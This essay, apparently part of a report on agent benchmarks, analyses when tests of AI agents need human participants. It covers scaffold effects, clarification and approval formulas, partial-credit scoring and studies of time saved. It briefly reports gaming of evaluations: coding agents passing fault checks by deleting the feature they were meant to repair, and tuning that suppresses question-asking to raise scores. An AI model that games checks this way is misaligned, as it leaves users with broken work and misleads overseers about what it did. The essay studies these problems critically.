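The formula attributes the change in a bounded system's score to the rules, but part of the original gap may come from the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models that appear on a SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. The median difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 15.6 points, compared with a median range of 12.0 points between models using the same scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point difference could reverse the 6-point lead in the invented example.

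A better scaffold may also be better at the real work, but developers can keep adjusting a scaffold and choose the version that scores highest, and some of that gain may not carry over to new tasks. In 115 of 162 runs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where language models adjusted the scaffolds, the final version's score on the test tasks was lower than the best score during tuning. The drop could reflect overfitting or a difference between the two sets of tasks, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Test material can also leak directly into an agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of τ-bench's official agents loads worked examples that overlap with the test set.

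Tuning is a particular problem for bounded systems. On a benchmark where nobody answers, the easiest way to raise such a system's score is to stop it asking questions. If guesses succeed 45% of the time, replacing every stop with a guess raises the example system's score from 42% to 60%. A developer who tuned for the score would push q towards zero and remove the behaviour the company wanted. To avoid this, a tester can run both designs in the same scaffold, changing only whether the system stops, on tasks that neither developer used for tuning.

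### Wrong answers from the person

It is easy to assume that every answer is right. Let a be the share of stopped tasks on which the person answers correctly. If the system succeeds with probability s after a correct answer and w after a wrong one, then

r = a × s + (1 − a) × w

In the example, r = 0.8 could mean that the person is always right and the system completes 80% of the tasks it asks about. If the person is wrong one time in four and the system never recovers from a wrong answer, r falls to 0.6. The bounded system then scores 66%, below the aided rival's 68%.

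Approvals can also be wrong. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system that lets people edit its plan, take over the work and approve actions. It includes a study of twelve people using the system. One participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of six recipes and accepted the list as "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent had not taken aquarium prices from the official website but trusted them anyway. Nobody in the study had money at stake, so customers might check more carefully. Still, an evaluator should not assume that a person who sees an error will correct it.

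The formula also treats c as fixed, which is reasonable only if the person waits to be asked. A person who can step in at any time may cause some tasks to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. When Wu and colleagues gave their simulated person more initiative, 27 more tasks succeeded, but 13 that had previously succeeded failed.

### Biases in favour of the person

Tests with people can exaggerate the value of human help when designers deliberately keep tasks that agents fail. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), for example, accepted a task template only if each leading model solved at most 10% of its instances. This is a reasonable way to find work where a person might matter, but it guarantees that the agent alone scores close to zero. The gain from adding a person is therefore a poor measure of how much a person would help with ordinary work.

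Luck makes the problem worse. An agent with an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks will fail about 50. If it retried those 50 alone, it would pass about 25. A tester who adds a person to the second attempt, without also having the agent retry alone, will credit the person with those 25. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this comparison, so their rescue rates may include tasks that the agent would have solved alone on a second try.

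Li proves a related result for benchmarks that keep only the tasks that most models in a panel fail. If the designers use the same answers for selection and scoring, a model's own vote on which tasks to keep can lower its score on those tasks but never raise it. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the average penalty was about 4 points with a panel of eight models and 0.4 points with a panel of 96. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the models on reworded prompts, using answers that were not used in the selection. A fresh run of the agent alone should therefore reduce this bias, but may not remove it.

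Extra information can bias a test in the same direction. GAIA comes with a human-written plan for solving each question, which agents do not normally see. *Magentic-UI* gave the plan to a simulated user, with instructions not to reveal the answer, and success rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user also supplied the final answer on 18% of tasks, where the agent had none. *Magentic-UI* calls such results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. That is hard to accept when the simulated user has a plan that neither the lone agent nor most real users would have.

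A second simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. With this user, the success rate reached 42.6%. When the whole system ran on o4-mini without a user, it scored 42.5% on a separate set of GAIA questions. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that replacing the system's model could have raised the score about as much as adding this user did.

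Withholding facts from the agent, as Wu and colleagues also do, is fair if only a person would have those facts at work. The test then needs a condition that shows how much the facts alone help. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) includes one. It runs agents on SWE-bench Verified with the full description, with a shortened version and nobody to ask, and with the shortened version plus a simulated user who has the full text. The gain from adding the user shows how much asking recovers, and the score with the full description shows how well the agent does when it doesn't need to ask. However, the simulated user also knows which files need changing, which the full description doesn't tell the agent, so the comparison still slightly favours working with a person.

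Finally, a test can count human time as free. Yi and colleagues value each way of working at its success rate times the value of a finished task, minus its cost. The dearer method is worth using only if the task is worth more than

break-even value = difference in cost / difference in success rate

In the invented example, suppose each of the 40 answers takes five minutes and a minute costs $1. The answers cost $200, or $2 per task attempted. With them, the bounded system scores 14 points higher than the autonomous system, so the break-even value of a completed task is $2 / 0.14, or about $14. On tasks worth less than that, the autonomous system is the better choice despite its lower score. If a failed task also does damage, such as booking the wrong flight, the break-even value is lower.

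### What to measure

Besides the three numbers in the formula, a tester needs to know the score expected from guessing and how much the rival gains from help, because the comparison depends on both.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| q | Run the bounded system with a person available and count the tasks on which it stops | Counting questions instead of tasks |
| c | Score the tasks on which it did not stop | Using the overall score |
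| r | Score the stopped tasks after people have answered with the knowledge and time they would have at work | Supplying perfect answers |
| g | Repeat the stopped tasks with no reply | Assuming that it is zero |
| Success by guessing | Repeat the stopped tasks with an instruction to finish alone | Testing on a different set of tasks |
| Rival's rescue rate | Give the autonomous system's results the same minutes of human help | Telling the reviewer which results failed |
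| Human minutes | Time the reading, answering and checking | Recording only the time spent typing |

Testers are more likely to skip repeating the stopped tasks than any other step. Palomba and colleagues show that if a tester has both the model's result and the person's result on the cases the model passed to the person, the tester can see the effect of passing on each case. Without the model's result, which the repeat provides, the tester can only compare cases just on either side of the point at which the model decides to defer, and the answer holds only for those borderline cases. With an agent, the tester can usually repeat the tasks by resetting the environment, though not on a live booking system.

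The number of stopped tasks limits how precise the answer is. With 100 tasks and q = 0.4, only 40 tasks are available to estimate r. If 32 of them succeed, a standard 95% interval for r runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. The lower end is just above the break-even value of 0.65 against the aided rival, and that value is itself an estimate. With 500 tasks and the same rates, there would be 200 stopped tasks, and the interval would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.86.

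## Deciding whether a test needs a person at all

Test runs with people cost far more than automated ones, and some decisions don't need them. A company that wants software to sort invoices overnight should test it without a person, because that is how it will run. If the company plans to give the same software to its accountants, it should have accountants use it in the test.

Most uses of a benchmark score come down to one of three questions, and each needs a different comparison:

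- *What can the system do unaided?* Run the agent alone.
- *How useful is it to a worker?* Compare the person alone with the person using the agent. The difference is the system's *uplift*, which is how much better or faster a person does with the system than without it.
- *Which design should we deploy?* Run each configuration with the people it would have in use, on the same human budget.

The best system can depend on the question. In an invented example, a firm's workers pass 70% of a set of tasks on their own. System A passes 60% alone and 82% with a worker, while system B passes 75% alone and 76% with a worker. For overnight work, B is better by 15 points. For equipping staff, A is better, with an uplift of 12 points against 6. A with a worker also beats B alone by 7 points, but the firm has to pay for the worker's time. If the ranking of real systems rarely changes like this, a buyer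 can rely on the cheap test without a person for all three questions.

### What a test of the agent alone does well

The automated runs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost less than $2 each. Ten minutes from a person paid $30 an hour would have added $5 to every run. Automated tests are also easier to repeat. A developer can rerun the same test overnight on each new version of a system and, allowing for chance, attribute any change in the score to the new version. This is harder when a test involves people, because they differ in skill and motivation, and someone who has already solved a task can't attempt it again as a newcomer. Each new version therefore needs new people or new tasks, and either can shift the score.

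An agent-alone score also clearly measures the model and its scaffold. But if a person working with an agent passes 80% of tasks, the tester can't tell from that figure alone whether the agent helped or the person would have passed 80% without it.

An agent-alone score can show that a test with people isn't worth running. A person can raise the success rate only on tasks that the agent fails, so if the agent passes 97%, a person can add at most 3 percentage points. A tester would need about 760 tasks in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 97% to 99%. People could add much more on the Remote Labor Index, where the best system fails 59% of projects. But this limit applies only to what the grader checks, and that may not include approvals.

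A test without a person can still use real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This score is useful evidence of how close AI systems are to doing these jobs, but it doesn't measure how much faster Epoch's staff would work with them.

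Whether a test of risk needs a person depends on the danger. To find out whether a system would delete files or move money when nobody is watching, testers should run it alone with the permissions it would really have. A test of whether it could help someone build a weapon needs a person working with it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests for this kind of misuse are in effect tests of a human–AI team, and that studying the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

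### The chess precedent

A person's contribution may also shrink as models improve, in which case a test with people measures an advantage that will soon disappear. Chess is the usual example. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and soon afterwards promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. Anicker (2025) explains in *When machines take over* that computers then calculated better than people but were weak at long-term planning, so each could make up for the other's weakness.

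Teams of people and computers did well at chess for some years, but even near the peak of the human contribution, how much people seemed to add depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares about 850 performances by teams in tournaments from 2005 to 2008, which allowed people unrestricted computer help, with a similar number by computers playing alone. It evaluates the moves with a stronger engine from 2013. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's choices, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes.

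The advantage then faded. *Cyborg evals*, a 2026 blog post, describes it as disputed between 2010 and 2017 and gone after that, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Anicker likewise writes that by 2017 human intervention could only make computers play worse.

Correspondence chess, in which players have nearly unlimited time and may use engines, shows how little room remains for a person to improve on an engine's play. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the world championship with a score of +2 (two more wins than losses), with one win coming from a clerical error. Edwards had won a major event with +9 in 1996, but strong events now regularly end without a single win. These events don't compare a team with an engine playing alone, so they can't measure the person's contribution directly. The frequent draws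 may also occur because chess tends to end in a draw when both sides play almost perfectly.

How far the chess precedent applies depends on what the person supplies. In chess, every relevant fact is on the board and the rules fix the goal, so a person can contribute only judgement, which a better engine can replace. The airline passenger in the rebooking example knows something that isn't in the reservation and has the authority to approve the change. A better model might guess which cabin the passenger wants more often, or remember it from an earlier trip, but it can't give the passenger's consent. Chess therefore gives us good reason to expect people's corrections to lose value as models improve, but weaker reason to expect the same of their information or approval.

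*Cyborg evals* suggests measuring the decline by plotting two scores as new models appear, one for the person with the agent and one for the agent alone. When the two lines meet on a representative set of tasks, the person no longer adds to the measured result. In chess, twenty years passed between Kasparov's defeat and AlphaZero. Agents have improved much faster than that on the Remote Labor Index, so a company that relies on one test result for years could easily be counting on an advantage that no longer exists.

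### The argument that benchmarks steer development

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should more often use *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The word "centaur" comes from chess teams that pair a person with a computer. The test's designer specifies who the person is, what the person and the system can each see and do, how to score the result, and how much computing and human time the team can use.

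Part of their argument is that developers improve what popular benchmarks measure. If benchmarks measure how well a system does a person's job on its own, developers will build systems that replace people, even where systems that help people would have been better for society. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, had already linked the goal of human-like AI to Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

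The first step is plausible, because tuning for a score can stop a bounded system from asking questions. It is less clear how much benchmarks matter compared with other influences on developers. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, agree that too much AI research aims at full automation, but attribute this partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. If companies pursue automation because it pays, a new leaderboard may change little. Kulveit and colleagues, who make a similar steering argument, note that economic models of the direction of technology seldom examine leaderboards or benchmark design.

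Economists also dispute the last step, that automation harms workers. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the effect on jobs depends on the economy and can't be inferred from the technology. If automating some tasks makes a product much cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers. By the same reasoning, a tool that makes each worker more productive could reduce employment if demand hardly grows.

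A company choosing a system can leave this dispute aside, because it concerns which benchmarks researchers should build. *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, raises two other objections to testing systems in isolation that bear more directly on the company's choice. The first is that models soon get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, which then stop distinguishing between them. Using harder work can also solve that problem, and it kept the Remote Labor Index difficult. The second is that a test without users can't easily show whether they can check the system's output, understand its explanations or get a useful answer to a follow-up question. Harder tasks don't solve this second problem, and a bounded system depends on users being able to do all three.

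### Three tiers of testing

Kulveit and colleagues don't propose abandoning tests of the agent alone. They say that such tests answer a different question from tests of a team, and that researchers too often treat it as the only question worth asking. They cite self-driving cars as systems that need rigorous testing on their own even though human drivers share the road and operators monitor the fleet. They propose three tiers:

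1. Test the system alone to screen for basic ability. This is fast and cheap, and it works at a large scale.
2. Use a substitute for the person, such as a language model, while developing how the system and the person will work together.
3. Test with real people before a deployment that matters, or to establish how well teams perform in a new field.

Most versions of a model would never reach the third tier, which removes much of the objection about cost. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest shared testing platforms and hired crowds, citing LMArena, a public leaderboard where volunteers choose between chatbots' answers. LMArena is only partly reassuring as a precedent, because choosing between two answers can take seconds, while a freelance project like those in the Remote Labor Index takes hours. The second tier is cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that today's simulated people probably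 show too little of the bias, fatigue and variety of real users, and would not accept simulations as a replacement for the third tier.

In reply to the objection that people make results noisy, Kulveit and colleagues argue that other sciences already know how to handle this. Testers can have each person work both with and without the system, recruit enough people, and report who took part. They can also measure how well a system adapts to different users, which makes the variation part of the test. Kulveit and colleagues single out one difficulty. People differ in how skilled they are at working with AI, so a system that happens to get more practised users will look better than it is. They want researchers to develop a measure of that skill early on.

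Against the further objection that good collaboration is a matter of opinion, Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of it shows up in behaviour a tester can count. What to count depends on how the person and the agent divide the work. When the agent recommends and the person decides, the tester can check how often the person was right to overrule it. When the agent acts and the person supervises, it matters more what share of errors the person catches and whether their attention lasts. Standard questionnaires can cover trust and mental effort. These measures make the test more informative, but someone still has to decide how many extra successes justify a more tiring job.

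They suggest a modest first experiment in which developers would work on real problems from open-source projects. It would compare a person alone, an AI system alone, and two kinds of teamwork, one live and one where the partners take turns. These cover all the conditions a full comparison needs. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Haupt and Brynjolfsson report results from such a test, so their case rests on argument and other researchers' studies.

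### Judging the reliability of the joint system

Radpour (2026) applies a similar argument to safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. The paper disputes a conclusion from LabSafety Bench, a test of how well models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's designers judged current models unsafe to deploy, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a person in the laboratory would also be looking for hazards, so an accident would happen only if both the person and the model missed the same hazard.

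Let h be the share of hazards that the person finds, and m the share that the model finds. If their mistakes are independent, then

share of hazards missed by both = (1 − h) × (1 − m)

A person who finds 80% of hazards misses 20%. Adding a model that finds 70% would reduce the missed share to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the person is tired and finds only half, the model would reduce it from 50% to 15%. On these figures, a model that fails the 70% threshold could still prevent many accidents.

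These projections assume that the person and the model make mistakes independently. Hazards that are hard for people to notice may also be hard for the model. If the model misses 60% of the hazards that the person overlooks, instead of 30%, the share that both miss rises from 6% to 12%. The projections also assume that the person acts on the model's warnings. Even if the mistakes are independent, someone who ignores half of the model's correct warnings would let 13% of hazards through.

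Radpour acknowledges that people may rely on the model too much, and calls shared errors the most dangerous case. Suppose the person becomes less careful and finds only 60% of hazards, while the model misses 60% of the rest. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of hazards, more than the 20% the careful person missed alone. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, so gains are possible, but each workplace has to check whether it gets them.

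Much of that check takes little effort. A tester can give the same set of hazards to the model and to people separately, then count how many both miss. This shows the best result the pair could achieve if the person stayed as careful as when working alone and acted on every correct warning. A joint test is needed only if that result is good enough. It then shows how much of the possible gain remains when people become careless or dismiss warnings. False alarms also need counting, because each one takes time and too many may teach people to ignore the system.

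### Whether solo scores predict value with a partner

The case for testing with people is much weaker if the system that works best alone is also the one that helps most. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models two roles on seven tasks based on real work. Each model either produced the finished work itself or wrote advice for a weaker language model, the same one each time, which then produced the work. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs without knowing their origin, using criteria written for each task. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

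The rankings in the two roles were only modestly correlated, and the model that was best at doing the work was beaten as an assistant on five of the seven tasks. Advice could also make the worker do worse. On three tasks the worker ranked higher with no advice than with advice from any model, and only one model's advice was better than none on average. Without the unaided worker as a baseline, the test would have ranked the assistants but not shown that most of them didn't help on average.

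The losses on five tasks may have been narrow, so the modest correlation is better evidence that doing a task and helping with it are different skills. How much that matters for people is uncertain, because the worker was a language model. An experienced accountant might ignore bad advice that a weak model follows, or might be too busy to read good advice. Language models also judged the results, and a client might have judged them differently.

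Kulveit and colleagues cite two earlier studies that involved people. Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own could make its team with a person less effective, because people struggled to predict a complex system's behaviour. Chen and Chan compared two ways of using language models for creative work. Models that commented on people's drafts helped non-experts get closer to expert quality, but models that wrote the drafts made experts' work worse. The same kind of model can help or hinder people depending on its role, and an agent-alone score can't measure that difference.

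#### Ratings from people using a coding agent

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a much larger group of users. They studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people direct through a chat window. About 15,000 people used it for their own programming, in more than 36,000 sessions. After each stretch of work, the chat window showed a prompt to rate the agent from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions (1,747), giving an average of 4.07 stars.

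The researchers randomly assigned new conversations to different versions of the agent. One experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and a later one compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. To include unrated sessions, they trained a model to predict ratings from features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had sent finished code to the project. Using these predictions, corrected against the real ratings, made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower.

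Users were 5.9% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, and 7.8% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Yet GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks. The researchers matched each benchmark with the most similar user sessions and compared the changes in score and satisfaction. In the table, a positive number means the newer model did better.

| Type of work | Ratings, Claude 3.7 to 4 | Benchmark, Claude 3.7 to 4 | Ratings, Claude 4 to GPT-5 | Benchmark, Claude 4 to GPT-5 |
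|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing continuous integration (automatic builds and tests) | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified problems | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Deep research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
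| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

For the two Claude models, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the changes in ratings and the changes in benchmark scores. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report a weak negative correlation, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. Recalculating from the seven rows of their published figures gives about 0.63 for the first comparison and +0.30 for the second, so the claim that ratings and benchmarks moved in opposite directions is unreliable.

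Seven rows are too few to settle the question anyway. Without the row for continuous integration, the recalculated +0.30 becomes about −0.35. The ratings in each row are also uncertain. Before predicted ratings were added, the 95% interval for the overall difference extended about 8 points either side, with 150 ratings for each Claude model. Some rows may rest on as few as 35 ratings, which would widen their intervals to about 16 points either side. Only four of the fourteen changes in ratings are larger than that.

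The overall result is more reliable. GPT-5 led on most benchmarks, yet people randomly assigned to it were less satisfied. They also sent 32% fewer messages, and their sessions included 16% fewer transfers of code to the project, so the difference appeared in behavior as well as star ratings. Still, satisfaction doesn't measure success, since a user may be pleased with code that later fails or annoyed by a slow agent that gets the right answer. All the models ran in one scaffold, which may have suited some better than others. The experiments show which model people preferred to work with, but they can't measure uplift because they had no condition in which people worked without an agent.

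Together, these studies support using solo scores to discard systems that can't do the work, but not to choose an assistant from several capable ones.

### Choosing the conditions

A sensible order is to run the agent alone first and to add people when their results could change the decision.

| Decision | Conditions to run | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Let the system work with nobody available | Agent alone | End-to-end success, and pass^k if mistakes are hard to undo |
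| Check whether a new version is worse | Agent alone, with the same tasks and scaffold | A change larger than chance would explain |
| Judge the harm it could do unwatched | Agent alone, with the permissions it would have | Harmful actions as well as failed tasks |
| Judge whether it could help someone do harm | Person alone; person with agent | Uplift on the harmful task |
| Give it to staff as an assistant | Person alone; person with agent | Uplift in quality and time |
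| Use it to check people's work | Person alone and agent alone on the same cases; then both together | Errors that both miss, and warnings that people ignore |
| Choose between an autonomous and a bounded system | Each design with its intended people; each agent alone; person alone | Results for the same human budget |
| Compare many ways of asking a person for help | Agent with a simulated person; real people for the best few | Whether the ranking holds with real people |
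| Decide whether to keep a person involved | Agent alone; person with agent; repeat for major new models | Whether the person's contribution is shrinking, including approvals that the score ignores |

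## Giving credit for work a person could finish

A benchmark that scores only end-to-end success gives no credit for unfinished work, so it can't measure how useful that work is to a person who will finish the job. Test designers can instead score an unfinished result by the share of tests it passes, the checkpoints it reaches, an expert's rubric, or the time a person needs to finish it.

### Counting what the agent got right

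The simplest partial score is the share of tests passed:

score = tests passed / all tests

*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of work on websites, reports this alongside its ordinary success rate, but counts a check as failed if it depends on an earlier check that failed. In the flight rebooking, an agent that opened the wrong passenger's reservation would get no credit for then choosing the right flight.

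This score weights every check equally, and an agent can score well by removing what it should have fixed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested whether coding agents could repair faults that researchers had planted in proposed software changes. An agent could pass every fault check by deleting the new feature along with its fault, so the researchers also checked that the new files still existed and contained code. When they later tightened this check, nine runs moved from "repaired" to "feature removed".

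Checkpoints divide a task into stages that each carry points. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks, combines them with end-to-end success:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × full success

Full success is one if the agent passes every checkpoint and zero otherwise. An agent that earns nine points out of ten scores 0.45, and the tenth point raises that to 1, so the last point adds eleven times as much to the score as any earlier one. The designers wanted a strong incentive to finish, but a bounded system that leaves the last step to a person by design scores below 0.5. Checkpoints can also reward steps that give a person nothing to use, such as finding the right folder.

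Some benchmarks convert a partial score into a pass or a fail. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores work from 0 to 10 and counts a task as passed at 60%, so its pass rate is not directly comparable to that of a benchmark that requires work to pass every check.

A rubric is a list of requirements, ideally written by someone who does the work professionally. The usual score is the share of requirements met, sometimes with more weight on the important ones. The scoring guide in *MCP-Bench* (2025), a test of how well agents use software tools, gives 9 out of 10 for meeting 19 of 20 requirements, however much the missing one matters.

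A single missing requirement can matter a great deal. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, describes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell behind schedule. If that deadline were one of twenty requirements, an answer that missed only the deadline would still get credit for the other nineteen.

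To prevent this, a rubric can separate critical items from optional ones, as UpBench's does. A strict version of the rule is:

score = 0 if any critical item fails; otherwise, weight of items met / weight of all items

This rule would fail the tax answer only if whoever wrote the rubric had thought of the deadline and marked it as critical. It also gives zero to a draft with a critical gap that a person could fill in a minute, so a mediocre draft can score higher than one that is almost ready.

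### Measuring the work that remains

A company whose staff will finish the work can measure the benefit directly:

time saved = time alone − (time to review + time to repair or redo)

The result is negative if the draft takes up more time than it saves. A full measurement also includes the time the person spends writing instructions and waiting for the agent.

The share of checks passed is a poor guide to how long a person would need to finish a draft, because the person usually doesn't know which checks failed. A draft that passes 90% of its checks may contain one error that takes hours to find, since the person has to review every part of it.

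In an invented example, an accountant needs 300 minutes to write a cash-flow report alone, and a ten-item rubric describes a good report. Draft A passes nine items but fails a critical one because a spreadsheet cell contains the wrong exchange rate, which makes the total wrong. The accountant needs 150 minutes to find the error and 30 to correct everything that depends on it. Draft B passes only seven items, and one of the three it fails is critical, but it opens with a note listing the three missing parts. The accountant checks it in 40 minutes and writes the missing parts in 80.

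| Measure | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items passed | 90% | 70% |
| TheAgentCompany's formula, with equal points | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Strict rubric with critical items | 0 | 0 |
| Time to finish | 180 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Time saved | 120 minutes | 180 minutes |

Draft B scores lower on the rubric but saves an hour more, partly because its note means the accountant doesn't have to search. A benchmark can give credit for such honesty. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether agents recover from errors, has a separate category, "correction only", for an agent that corrects the error but leaves the customer's request unfinished. To qualify, the agent has to acknowledge the remaining work or transfer the customer to a human agent.

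Measuring time also has a serious fault, because it rewards errors nobody notices. If the accountant skimmed draft A and signed it after 40 minutes, the recorded saving would be 260 minutes, the best result of all. Someone else therefore has to check the finished report before the saving counts. The result also depends on the reviewer.

Counting corrections takes less work than timing people. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) scored 14 features of dashboards that coding agents had built. A feature earned 3 if it worked the first time, 2 if it worked after one message describing the fault, and 1 if it never worked. The number of 2s, called the "repair burden" in the study, is a lower bound on how often a person had to step in. However, a fault that is obvious on the screen counts the same as one that takes an hour to discover.

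### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated time savings across a wide range of jobs. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of digital work from 44 occupations, such as legal, accounting and nursing tasks. For its 220 public tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. The researchers then asked how long a task would take if a professional tried the model first and did the work alone whenever the result wasn't good enough:

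expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time alone

Experts preferred GPT-5's work in 39% of comparisons, which is its *win rate*. The model took about 4.5 minutes per task, and reviewing its result took a professional 109 minutes. Doing the task alone took 404 minutes on average. If the professional redoes the 61% of tasks where the model's work was not preferred, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. By the same calculation with wages and model fees, the work is 1.18 times cheaper.

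| Model | Win rate | Speed if the professional tries once | Speed if the professional keeps trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

A figure below 1 means that using the model wastes time. Trying the model once saves time only if its win rate exceeds the time spent running it and reviewing its draft, divided by the time a professional would take alone. That threshold is about 28% here. GPT-4o's win rate was well below it, even though the model produced drafts 327 times faster than a professional.

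The last column assumes that the professional never gives up and that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. But the model may fail some tasks every time, and retrying those would waste hours. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, since people improve their instructions after a failure and review faster as they get to know the task.

The formula also assumes that a losing draft is worthless and that the professional starts again from nothing, but the researchers' own data suggest that many losing drafts are usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", just under half were "acceptable but subpar", and 23% judged the model's work to be better than the professional's. If a professional redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts and used the rest as they were, the expected time would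 fall to about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast as working alone. That is optimistic, because subpar drafts often need repair. Still, the estimated speedup depends heavily on what happens to losing drafts.

These figures are modeled estimates, and nobody timed professionals doing the tasks with GPT-5. The professionals reported how long the tasks took them alone, other experts checked those reports, and the review times come from graders. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which were about 3% of GPT-5's losses.

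Patwardhan and colleagues kept the same speed and cost figures in the 2026 conference version of *GDPval*, but their poster updated the quality results, with the top model winning or tying about 74% of comparisons. With that figure in the formula and the other times unchanged, a person would finish a task in about 219 minutes, 1.8 times as fast as working alone. Even with a model that always won, they would be only 3.6 times as fast, because they would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. As models improve, further savings depend increasingly on making their work quicker to check.

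#### Recorded times on the same tasks

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded times for 220 tasks that experts did both with and without AI. The experts with AI used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window, and their times include prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They took about 23% less time on average, making them about 1.3 times as fast. These times are better evidence than the formula because they cover the whole job. However, different people worked in the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from differences between the people.

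Zeinali and colleagues also calculate how much expert time an AI system saves by working alone. If the system's work wins or ties, they credit the expert's time minus the system's running time. If it loses, they credit nothing. By this measure, GLM 5.2, an openly available model, saves about 98 minutes (1.64 hours) per task. The calculation doesn't include time for reviewing the work. Subtracting the 109 minutes that reviews took in GDPval would more than cancel the average saving, though an expert might also have saved time by finishing some of the losing drafts.

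GDPval's tasks also leave little for a person to clarify, because each prompt supplies the full context. When the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and similar benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but say the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean full automation. Consistent with the link they expect to usefulness, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) finds that larger gains on GDPval accompany faster growth in businesses' use of the company's most capable models, although growth in use doesn't measure time saved.

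### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Software tasks allow a more direct comparison between automatic scores and the work left for a person. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gave 18 real programming tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed all the project's tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial extra work.

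The tests missed many things that matter to a project. All four submissions that passed the project's tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting or similar faults. One also had a fault in its main function.

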